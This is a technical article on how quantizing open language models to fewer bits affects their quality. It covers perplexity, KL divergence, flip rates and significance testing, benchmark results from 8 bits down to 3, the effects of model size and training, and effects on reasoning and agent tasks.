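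The 4-bit MLC copy of Llama 3.2 1B, which had 1% of all downloads of new models on Hugging Face, probably lets many people use the model without completing Meta's access form. A web page that runs the model in a visitor's browser has to fetch the weights automatically, so it could hardly make every visitor log in to Hugging Face and complete the form first.

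## How the loss from quantization is measured

Users can often choose among dozens of quantized copies of the same model, which publishers rank using several measures. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) divides these measures into capability metrics and distance metrics. Capability metrics, such as perplexity and benchmark scores, measure how well a copy performs. Distance metrics, such as KL divergence, measure how much it differs from the original, whether or not it performs worse.

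### Perplexity

Perplexity depends on the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens that actually come next in a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token))

A model with a perplexity of 6 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. llama.cpp's contributors normally measure it on Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. llama.cpp's *Perplexity* gives these results for Llama 3 8B, all without an importance matrix:

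| Copy | Perplexity | KL divergence | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 6.234 | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| Q6_K | 6.253 | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 6.407 | 0.0313 | 91.9% |
| Q2_K | 9.752 | 0.4451 | 71.1% |

The 16-bit original has a perplexity of about 6.232.

Perplexity takes little computation, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the copy gives them 0.25 and 1. The perplexity is 2 in both cases, although the copy has halved one probability and doubled the other. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization changes the logarithms of token probabilities much as symmetric noise would. Even large amounts of such noise leave the perplexity the same, but they can make the generated text worse.

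Perplexity is also a poor way to compare different models. Their tokenizers may split the text differently, and fine-tuning usually raises perplexity even when people prefer the new model's answers. Even copies of one model can have the same perplexity but different benchmark scores. Kurt measured a perplexity of 7.43 for both the Q5_0 and Q5_K_S copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but they scored 79.1% and 75.7%, respectively, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Some of that gap may be due to chance.

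### KL divergence and total variation

At each position in the text, KL divergence is

KL = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where *p* is the original's probability for a token, *q* is the copy's, and the sum covers every possible next token. The published figure is normally the average over all positions, in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

Suppose there are only three possible tokens. The original gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the copy gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The divergence is

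0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027

Both models rank the same token first, so a program that always takes the most likely token would produce the same text at this point. But a program that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would choose the second token 30% of the time instead of 20%.

Calculating KL divergence requires probabilities from both the original and the copy. llama.cpp saves the original's outputs in a file, which takes up 37 GiB for Llama 3 on Wikitext-2. To save space, it rounds them to 16 bits, and this alone causes a divergence of 0.0006, about 40% of the figure for Q8_0. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is least reliable for the copies closest to the original. It can return negative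 values, which are impossible for a KL divergence. Tiny differences in divergence between 8-bit files may therefore be measurement error.

It is also hard to tell from a KL divergence how often a copy will behave differently. Total variation is easier to interpret:

total variation = ½ × Σ |p − q|

In the example, the total variation is 0.1, which means that 10% of the probability has moved from one token to another. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average of 0.1 would therefore mean that the top token changed at about 10% of positions.

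For one model and one text, the share of changed tokens grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence, but the conversion factor varies fourfold across models and texts. Felicio compared pairs of compression methods that were tested on different models and texts and whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. The method with the lower KL divergence changed more tokens in 11% of cases, while the method with the lower total variation did so in 1%. Publishers rarely report total variation, so KL figures are best compared only when they come from the same model and text.

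### Top-1 agreement

Top-1 agreement is simpler:

top-1 agreement = positions where both models rank the same token first ÷ all positions

Unsloth's "top-1 accuracy" measures how often the quantized model's most likely token matches the original's, not how many answers are correct. It also ignores the size of a change. The models disagree if two tokens' probabilities go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, but agree after a much larger change, from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.55 and 0.45.

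In these tests, both models read the same text at every position, so an early disagreement has no effect on later tokens. In normal use, a model continues from its own output, and small differences compound. If a copy agrees with the original on 95% of tokens and disagreements are independent, the chance of an identical 32-token output is

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

or about 19%. At the 91.9% agreement of the Q4_K_M copy in the table, it would be about 7%. Disagreements are not really independent. They are more common where the original is undecided, so they probably cluster in some outputs and leave more of the others identical. A different output may also be just as good, since "The answer is 12" and "It's 12" are both correct if the answer is 12.

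### Benchmark scores and flips

A benchmark score is usually the share of questions a model answers correctly. It is closer to what most users care about than the other measures, but things other than quantization can change it. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. They saw a much smaller drop in a spot check with different software, so they suspected a bug in vLLM, the program that ran the first test.

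A stable score can also hide many changed answers. Dutta and colleagues introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

flip rate = (losses + gains) ÷ questions

where a loss is a question that only the original answers correctly and a gain is one that only the copy does. They tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one of the schemes, an 8-bit version of GPTQ, had a negligible number of flips. The flip rate leaves out answers that change from one wrong option to another, which would add another 20–40% to the figures.

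Gains in correct answers nearly match losses, even though a random change to a multiple-choice answer is more likely to make it wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most probable options, which is usually smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. With 4-bit Llama 2 70B on the MMLU knowledge test, 5.0% of the right answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, the copy loses 30 of those. It also changes about 53 wrong answers, and if a third of them become right, it gains about 18. The score falls by only 1.2 points, but 4.8% of the answers have switched between right and wrong.

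Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter because a compressed model is meant to replace the original without users noticing. They also found that copies with more flips did worse in open-ended conversations, as judged by GPT-4. Kübler and colleagues object that flips occur even without quantization. When they reran the same 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B, sometimes with different software or hardware, tiny rounding differences flipped 1.3–2.8% of the answers. They also found an 8-bit copy with 8.7% flips and no detectable loss of accuracy. A high flip rate is good evidence that a copy behaves differently, but does not by itself show that the copy is worse.

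Other distance metrics have the same limitation. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested Teuken-7B in Q4_0 on a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. Accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7%, while 4.84% of answers flipped and the total variation was 0.56. This large total variation covers only the first token after each question, while the accuracy score takes each answer option as a whole, so some of the change may just be in how the model would begin its answer.

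Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from their direction:

copy's score = original's score + (gains − losses) ÷ questions

Across 28 copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a coding model, those with higher KL divergence tended to score lower, with correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the 17 Qwen and 16 Devstral copies closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant. In these groups, KL divergence still correlated with the number of flips, but it did not predict whether they were gains or losses. Perplexity and top-1 agreement were no better at predicting scores.

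The researchers work at ByteShape, which publishes quantized copies and benefits if users give less weight to its rivals' lower KL figures. They also chose the cut-off for the closest copies so that the correlation would not be significant. They got a similar result when they selected copies that scored at least 99% as high as the original, but this narrows the range of scores, which also weakens any correlation. Their data show that KL divergence can identify badly damaged copies. Among the best copies, the differences in ability may be too small for the benchmarks to detect.

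*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) supports using KL divergence as a rough check. In tests that deliberately disturbed the models by varying amounts, every model kept its original accuracy while the divergence was below 0.01. The quantizer bartowski similarly advises in *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)* that a copy closer to the original is not necessarily better.

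### Retained capability

Claims that a copy retains some percentage of a model's ability usually refer to a ratio of benchmark scores:

retained capability = copy's score ÷ original's score

Kurt defines loss in this way, as do Nikolić and colleagues in their 99% test. The ratio can be misleading for multiple-choice tests because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. Subtracting the score expected from guessing corrects for this:

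retained capability above chance = (copy's score − chance) ÷ (original's score − chance)

For questions with four options, chance is 25%. The two definitions then give these results:

| Original's score | Copy's score | Simple ratio | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 93% | 90% |
| 75% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 75% | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| 35% | 30% | 86% | 50% |

In the third row, the copy is only guessing, but by the simple ratio it still keeps a third of the original's ability. The definitions give the same result when guessing almost never works, as in most mathematics and coding tests. Subtracting chance makes sense for multiple-choice tests, but the result becomes unreliable if the original is barely better than guessing. In the last row, a one-point change in the copy's score moves the result by 10 percentage points.

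### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that it could have asked, so part of any score is luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, which is the typical size of this luck, for a test with right and wrong answers:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. For a model that scores 80%, it works out as follows:

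| Questions | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (such as AIME25) | 7.3 points | 66–94% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 72–88% |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 1.1 points | 78–82% |

A 30-question test can therefore detect a collapse in the score, but not a loss of a few points. The formula is valid only if the questions are independent. If several questions are about the same passage, the true standard error can be more than three times what the formula gives.

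The simplest way to compare two models is to combine their standard errors:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For two models that score about 80% on GSM8K, this gives 1.6 points. But an original and its copy answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises both scores. A paired test removes this shared luck by comparing the models question by question. If the copy is no worse than the original, the standard error of the difference is

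√(flip rate ÷ n)

With 1,319 questions and 10% of answers flipping between right and wrong after quantization, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.9 percentage points. Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the two models' scores as independent overstates this uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical comparison, where scores are near 50% and 10% of answers flip.

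Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that flipped, meaning those that either the original or the copy answered correctly, but not both. If the copy is no worse, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Suppose 100 of 1,319 answers flip, with 60 losses and 40 gains. The score falls by 1.5 points, which is less than the 1.6-point standard error from simply comparing the two scores. But 100 fair coin tosses produce 60 or more heads only 2.8% of the time, so the paired test gives fairly good evidence of a real loss. With about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues could detect a loss of 0.3 points.

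Testing many copies makes it more likely that one will look worse by chance. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave coding models 115 programming problems, with three attempts at each. A 4-bit AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B failed 16 attempts that the original passed and passed 5 that the original failed. The difference was significant on its own (p = 0.027) but not after correcting for the study's eight comparisons (p = 0.21). This does not show that the copy was as good as the original, since the estimated loss was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 6.1.

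Repeated attempts are still useful, because most models generate tokens partly at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this randomness usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions does. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore reveal much smaller differences.

### Who runs the tests

Most users rely on comparisons by people in the community, who may have a stake in the result. localbench tested 53 quantized copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B: 27 from bartowski, 21 from Unsloth, 3 from lmstudio-community and 2 from ggml-org. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* describes the method, which uses about 250,000 tokens of text divided among coding, chat, tool calling, science, non-Latin scripts and documents of up to about 30,000 tokens. The program records the 40 most likely tokens at each position and uses them to calculate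 KL divergence. It does this only for the prompts, not for answers that the models would write.

Every copy used the chat template from Google's release, which makes the comparison of the weights fairer but means the test can't detect a faulty template in a publisher's file. The 16-bit reference was a GGUF file made by Unsloth, one of the four publishers compared. If Unsloth had converted the model differently from the others, its own copies would have had an advantage. localbench found that the Q8_0 files from all four publishers were identical, which suggests that Unsloth had no such advantage.

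The Q8_0 files had a KL divergence of 0.222 on non-Latin scripts and 0.466 on long documents. The long-document figure is slightly higher than llama.cpp's result for a Q2_K copy of Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text, although Q8_0 is a far more precise format. localbench attributes its high figures to more demanding text, but differences in model and method may also contribute.

The developer known as oobabooga runs localbench and took its measurements with TextGen, their own program for running models. None of the tested copies were oobabooga's, so oobabooga had no obvious reason to favour one publisher. However, the tests promote TextGen and now bring in money. Only paying subscribers can see the results of oobabooga (2026), *qwen 3 6 27b gguf quality benchmark*, which compares 87 files from seven publishers.

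Unsloth has a more direct interest in the results of its test, Divergence-300, because the test compares Unsloth's files with those of its rivals. For each of 300 prompts, the original model and the quantized copy generate 32 tokens, always choosing the most likely one. The prompts include long documents and text in non-Latin scripts. Unsloth designed the test because top-1 agreement covers only one prediction at a time and is a poor guide to how a model behaves in use.

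This is a sensible way to measure how differences compound, but the result depends heavily on the scoring rule. A copy with 95% agreement per token and independent disagreements would score 19% if only identical outputs counted, but 48% if the score were the average share of the 32 tokens produced before the first difference. Sampling gives a standard error of up to 2.9 points if each prompt counts as a match or a mismatch. The test checks only whether the copy writes the same text as the original, so a copy gets no credit for solving a problem in different words.

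## What survives on standard benchmarks from 8 bits to 3

Kurt made 13 llama.cpp copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from the same 16-bit GGUF file and ran them and the 16-bit original on five benchmarks. GSM8K tests school arithmetic, and MMLU tests general knowledge. HellaSwag tests whether the model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage. IFEval tests whether it follows instructions, such as a length limit, and TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with popular misconceptions. The published command doesn't use an importance matrix, so files from publishers who use one may do slightly better, especially the smallest files.

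The bits per weight in this selection are calculated from the file sizes.

| Format | Reduction in file size | Bits per weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | 16 | 69.47 |
| Q8_0 | 46.9% | 8.5 | 69.41 |
| Q5_0 | 65.2% | 5.6 | 69.92 |
| Q4_K_M | 69.4% | 4.9 | 69.15 |
| Q3_K_M | 75.0% | 4.0 | 68.07 |
| Q3_K_S | 77.2% | 3.6 | 65.49 |

Q4_K_M loses 0.3 points and Q3_K_M loses 1.4. Going from Q3_K_M to Q3_K_S saves only another 338 MiB but loses another 2.6 points, more than all the earlier compression combined. Even Q3_K_S averages 3.6 bits per weight, so Kurt's results don't show what happens at 3 bits.

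The Q5_0 copy scored 0.45 points higher than the original, but this is probably noise. Kurt's standard errors imply an uncertainty of roughly half a point in each average, and with 13 copies in the test, at least one was likely to score high by chance. Q5_K_S, which has exactly the same file size as Q5_0, scored 0.45 points below the original. Kurt advises caution about gains over the original but still ranks Q5_0 above Q6_K and Q8_0 because it is smaller and scored higher. The score differences behind that ranking are too small to trust. Q4_K_M scored 0.3 points below the original, which is also too small a difference to show whether it lost anything.

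### Which abilities suffer most

The average hides large differences between the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_M | Q3_K_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.63 | 77.41 | 73.16 | 68.31 |
| IFEval | 78.93 | 79.06 | 77.19 | 73.89 |
| MMLU | 63.50 | 62.43 | 62.01 | 59.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 54.79 | 54.49 | 54.56 | 54.08 |
| HellaSwag | 72.51 | 72.35 | 73.41 | 71.87 |

At Q3_K_S, arithmetic accounts for nearly half of the total loss, while HellaSwag hardly changes. One likely reason is that a GSM8K answer takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. In HellaSwag, the model only has to rank four given endings.

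Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, found another reason why quantization harms some tasks more than others. The rounding errors in a copy's weights are the same for every task, but their effect depends on the numbers the weights multiply, which vary with the task. When the researchers ran 3-bit models on GSM8K, HellaSwag and Wikipedia text, the errors distorted the models' internal signal most on GSM8K.

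MMLU seems to hold up better than arithmetic until the scores are corrected for guessing. Q3_K_S keeps 59.31 ÷ 63.50, or about 93%, of the original's MMLU score. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing lowers this figure:

(59.31 − 25) ÷ (63.50 − 25) ≈ 89%

GSM8K needs no such correction, and the copy keeps 88% on it. By this measure, Q3_K_S damages knowledge about as much as arithmetic. The damage to knowledge is uneven, however, with the copy's score falling 6.5 points in the humanities but only 0.4 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

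The scoring rule can also change the result. The GSM8K scores above accept a correct number wherever the program can find it in the answer. Kurt also reports a stricter score, which counts only answers in a fixed format:

| Copy | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.6 | 24.6 |
| Q5_0 | 79.1 | 37.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 77.4 | 14.5 |
| Q3_K_S | 68.3 | 22.1 |

Under strict scoring, Q4_K_M keeps 59% of the original model's score and the smaller Q3_K_S keeps 90%. These figures make no sense as a measure of arithmetic ability. Rounding seems to have changed how often the model writes its final answer in the form the scoring program expects, which is a poor indicator of whether it can do the sum.

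### Larger models usually lose less

A single 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 can't show whether other models would do as well. Zhou and colleagues tested ten models from five families on 11 benchmarks. They corrected for guessing and gave equal weight to commonsense, knowledge and reasoning. The following table shows how much of its ability each Qwen3 model kept after quantization with GPTQ:

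| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 101% | 71% | 31% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 101% | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 96% | 81% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 98% | 88% |

At 8 bits, model size made no difference. At 4 bits, the smallest model lost 29% of its ability and the largest lost 2%. Calling 4 bits "nearly lossless" is therefore reasonable for models of 4 billion parameters or more, but not for the tiny models that people run on phones.

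Llama shows the same pattern. In earlier tests that Zhou and colleagues cite, 3-bit GPTQ lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 73.7 to 59.2, but the 70B model's only from 79.0 to 77.0.

*Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests llama.cpp's formats on much larger models. Its nine benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding, and general knowledge in English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter model in the last row on R1's answers.

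| Model | Original | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (671B) | 83.5 | 82.7 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 (671B) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 (671B) | 76.7 | 75.6 | 75.2 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen (32B) | 77.8 | 77.9 | 77.4 |

R1 lost 2.0 points at Q3_K_M, more than the 1.4 that Kurt's 8-billion-parameter model lost in the same format. This doesn't contradict the size effect, because R1's tests were harder and included competition mathematics. On MMLU, which both studies used, R1 kept 98% of its above-chance score and Kurt's model kept 96%. The comparison is rough because Zhao and colleagues got the 671B originals' scores from online services, so some of the differences may come from the software.

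Why would a larger model tolerate rounding better? Each layer passes its output to the next, so errors from early layers affect everything after them. Zhou and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

error after a layer ≈ G × error before it + Q

where *Q* is the new error that the layer's own rounded weights add, and *G* is the factor by which the layer magnifies or shrinks the error it receives. Both errors are measured relative to the strength of the signal. Suppose a model has 30 layers and each adds 0.01. If *G* is 1, the final error is 0.30. If *G* is 1.05, it is 0.66, and if *G* is 0.95, it is 0.16. In the smaller Qwen3 models, the middle layers kept magnifying the error, while in the larger ones they mostly passed it on unchanged or shrank it slightly. The larger models also tended to add less new error in each layer.

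*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compares trained models with untrained ones with random weights. Quantization changed the weights by almost the same relative amount in both, but much less error built up in the trained models. Each layer in the trained models tended to add error in the opposite direction to the error it received, so the two partly cancelled out. Removing this effect sharply increased the final error. Training thus seems to give models some unintended protection against rounding.

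### The number of bits is only part of it

Zhou and colleagues also compared quantization methods. Besides plain rounding, AWQ and GPTQ, they tested SpQR, which stores a small number of outlier weights at higher precision. At 4 bits, every method kept between 87% and 98% of the ability of the four models below. At 3 bits, the results ranged from 38% to 92%:

| Model | Plain rounding | AWQ | GPTQ | SpQR |
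|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 73% | 82% | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 73% | 68% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 84% | 82% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 83% | 83% | 91% |

For Llama 3 8B, switching from plain rounding to SpQR at 3 bits preserved more of the model's ability than going from 3-bit to 4-bit GPTQ did. Part of SpQR's advantage comes from the extra space it uses for outliers, so it isn't strictly a 3-bit method. llama.cpp's Q3_K files aren't strictly 3-bit either, which helps explain why Kurt's copies did so much better than most of these.

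Which tensors get more bits also matters. Zhao and colleagues made a version of Q3_K_M that gives more bits to some of the feed-forward tensors and a few smaller parts of the network. On R1, it scored 83.0 with an average of 3.59 bits per weight, while the standard Q3_K_M scored 81.4 with 3.81. Zhao and colleagues were testing their own recipe, so the result deserves some caution.

A model can score much worse at 8 bits than at 4. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and 65.1% at 8 bits. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training the later Llama 3.3 70B on R1's answers, fell from 94.8% to 11.2% at 8 bits. Rounding weights to 8 bits shouldn't do more harm than rounding them to 4, and Q8_0 files show no comparable damage, so the particular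 8-bit scheme or the software that ran it probably caused the drop. Some 8-bit schemes for servers also round the values passing through the network, which is riskier than rounding only the weights.

### Whether longer training makes models more fragile

Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, because this improves the models without increasing the compute needed to run them. Several researchers have argued that the extra training also makes the models harder to compress.

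Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, based on more than 465 training runs, that the damage from post-training quantization grew with the amount of training data, until additional data made the quantized model worse. Their models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion training tokens.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from over 1,500 quantized checkpoints. Most of the analysis uses Pythia, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The researchers quantized checkpoints of six sizes with GPTQ and fitted this formula:

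increase in loss ≈ 0.017 × D^0.525 ÷ (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

*D* is the number of training tokens, *N* the number of weights and *P* the number of bits. The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity. According to the formula, training on ten times as much data multiplies the damage by 3.4, and having ten times as many weights divides it by 1.7. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the damage by 4.9.

The proposed explanation is that training gradually uses more of the available precision. Early on, each weight changes a lot between checkpoints, so the model has to work with rough values. Late in training, the changes are often in the third or fourth decimal place. If the model's last improvements depend on changes that small, rounding each weight to one of 16 values can erase them.

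Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest in *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* that thorough training leaves less redundancy in the weights. They report that 3-bit AWQ raised the perplexity of Llama 3 8B from 9.2 to 11.6, but that of the newer Qwen3-8B-Base from 10.4 to 23.8. Their own tables give reason to doubt this comparison. The 23.8 comes from a run with a separate scale for every 128 weights, while a run with coarser scales, which should have done more damage, reached only 14.4. The first run may have had a fault, in which case most of the gap between the two families has nothing to do with training.

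The results from Zhou and colleagues don't support a simple link between training length and the ability lost to quantization either. The models' developers report training Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion and Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. With plain rounding at 3 bits, Llama 2 kept much more of its ability than the other three. But with AWQ and SpQR, Qwen3-8B did better than Llama 2 7B, despite about 18 times as much training data. The families also differ in architecture and data, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of training length, but it suggests that a good quantization method can outweigh any such effect.

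Predictions in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* also look too pessimistic for today's formats. They put the increase in loss for a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits at 0.4 after 13 trillion tokens and 0.5 after 18 trillion. Llama 3.1 8B, with about 15 trillion, should therefore lose a little over 0.4. Kurt measured a perplexity of 7.32 for the original and 7.74 for Q4_0, an increase in loss of

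ln(7.74 ÷ 7.32) ≈ 0.056

Q4_0 uses 4.6 bits per weight in this model rather than 4, but the prediction adjusted for that is still nearly 0.2, about three times the measured damage.

The strongest challenge concerns the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training, so later checkpoints have seen more data and also had a lower learning rate. Either could explain why they are more fragile. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) set out to separate the two in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*.

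The researchers began with models whose developers had published many checkpoints. One of these, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. During this period, the damage from 4-bit quantization rose early and then stayed fairly level. It rose sharply when the learning rate fell. By the end of the constant phase, SmolLM3 had seen about 3,300 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1,900 for the finished Llama 3.1 8B. If the amount of data were the main cause, the damage should have risen steadily long before the learning rate dropped.

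They then trained their own 160-million-parameter models on about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. Quantizing the finished models to 4 bits did similar damage regardless of how much data they were trained on. They also repeated the earlier experiment by Kumar and colleagues. With the original learning-rate schedule, more data again led to more damage. When they kept the rate constant until near the end, the increase was smaller in a 70-million-parameter model and disappeared in the 160-million-parameter one.

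They explain this by how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from their final values. At a low learning rate, a model can settle into a narrow valley, where even a small change from rounding raises the loss a lot. A higher learning rate tends to leave it in a wider valley. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints also seems to lead to wider valleys, and it reduced the damage from quantization in both their own models and OLMo 2, a family with up to 32 billion parameters.

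This is good evidence that the earlier studies overstated the role of data, but the controlled experiments used very small models. The results for large models are only correlational, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues acknowledge that the learning rate may not be the direct cause. The number of training tokens is a poor guide to how well a model will compress, and later training also affects the outcome. In SmolLM3, extending the context length made the model more robust to 3-bit quantization, while extra training on reasoning made it less so.

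### A large model at 4 bits or a small one at 16

When memory is fixed, users have to choose between a larger model at low precision and a smaller one at high precision. Zheng and colleagues' MMLU scores allow a direct comparison of these options within the Qwen3 family. The 4-bit and 8-bit models use GPTQ, and the sizes are calculated assuming that every 128 weights share a 16-bit scale.

| Approximate size | Model | Precision | MMLU |
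|---|---|---|---|
| 17 GB | Qwen3-32B | 4 bits | 80.6 |
| 15 GB | Qwen3-14B | 8 bits | 78.4 |
| 16 GB | Qwen3-8B | 16 bits | 74.7 |
| 8 GB | Qwen3-14B | 4 bits | 77.4 |
| 8 GB | Qwen3-4B | 16 bits | 69.7 |
| 4 GB | Qwen3-8B | 4 bits | 73.4 |
| 3 GB | Qwen3-1.7B | 16 bits | 60.0 |

The larger model scores higher in every comparison, by 6 to 13 points when the smaller model is at 16 bits. Quantizing the 32B model to 4 bits lowered its score by only 0.6 points, whereas choosing the 8B model instead would lower the score by 6.5. The 14B model at 4 bits scores higher than the 8B model at 16 bits and takes up half the space.

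MMLU probably overstates the advantage of larger models, since they can store more facts. On six commonsense tests, the 4-bit 32B model still leads the 16-bit 8B model, but the gap shrinks to about 2.5 points. Studies of other kinds of task also found advantages for larger quantized models. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits was smaller, faster and more accurate than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) finds that larger quantized reasoning models offer a better balance of accuracy and speed than smaller 16-bit ones.

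The larger model keeps this advantage only if its precision doesn't drop too far. In Zheng and colleagues' better 3-bit AWQ run, the 32B model scored 70.0 on MMLU and would take up about 12 GB. At 4 bits, the 14B model scored 77.4 in 8 GB, and even the 8B model beat the 32B model's score in 4 GB. A stronger 3-bit method would narrow this gap, but with these files, the extra parameters did not make up for the lost precision. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) recommends going lower, to the lowest stable precision, and using the saved memory for more parameters. That advice is for quantization-aware training, so it doesn't carry over to ordinary community copies.

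A smaller model can also catch up with a larger one if the user can check its answers. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter coding model eight attempts at each problem and used tests to pick the best one. The smaller model essentially matched a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on one benchmark and beat it on three others. Both models ran at 16 bits, so the smaller one needed about as much memory as the larger one would at 4 bits. With good tests, the 7B model with eight attempts may therefore be about as accurate as the 4-bit 32B model with one, although the user could also give the 32B model several attempts.

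## What survives in long reasoning, coding and agent tasks

Most of the benchmarks so far need only short answers, but many people want local models for longer work. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers a hard mathematics problem. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a program that runs code, and reading the results. In both cases the model builds on its own earlier output, so a copy that is slightly worse at each step might be much worse overall.

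### Why small errors could compound

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If the chance of a mistake at each step is *e*, the chance of success is

(1 − e)^1000

If a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step, and errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. If quantization raises the error rate to 0.15%, that chance falls to 22%, although the change would be hard to notice in a short answer.

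A model that can correct itself loses much less. If it catches nine mistakes in ten, the rates of uncorrected mistakes fall to 0.01% and 0.015%, and the chances of success rise to 90% and 86%. A coding agent can find mistakes by running its program, but a model without tools can only check its work by reasoning further, and the rounding affects that reasoning too.

Quantization affects some reasoning steps more than others. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of a 16-bit reasoning model and its 3-bit copy on the same text. The probabilities differed most at words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", where the model may abandon one line of reasoning for another, and hardly differed at mathematical symbols. The original model was already uncertain at most of the places where the two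 differed most.

Rounding may therefore change the steps a model takes to solve a problem more than it changes the model's arithmetic, and different steps can work just as well. In *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing a single step. They ran small Qwen3 agents with simulated 4-bit weights on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. At the first point where the 4-bit agent and its 16-bit original would have used tools differently, they replaced the 4-bit agent's action with the original's, then let the 4-bit agent continue.

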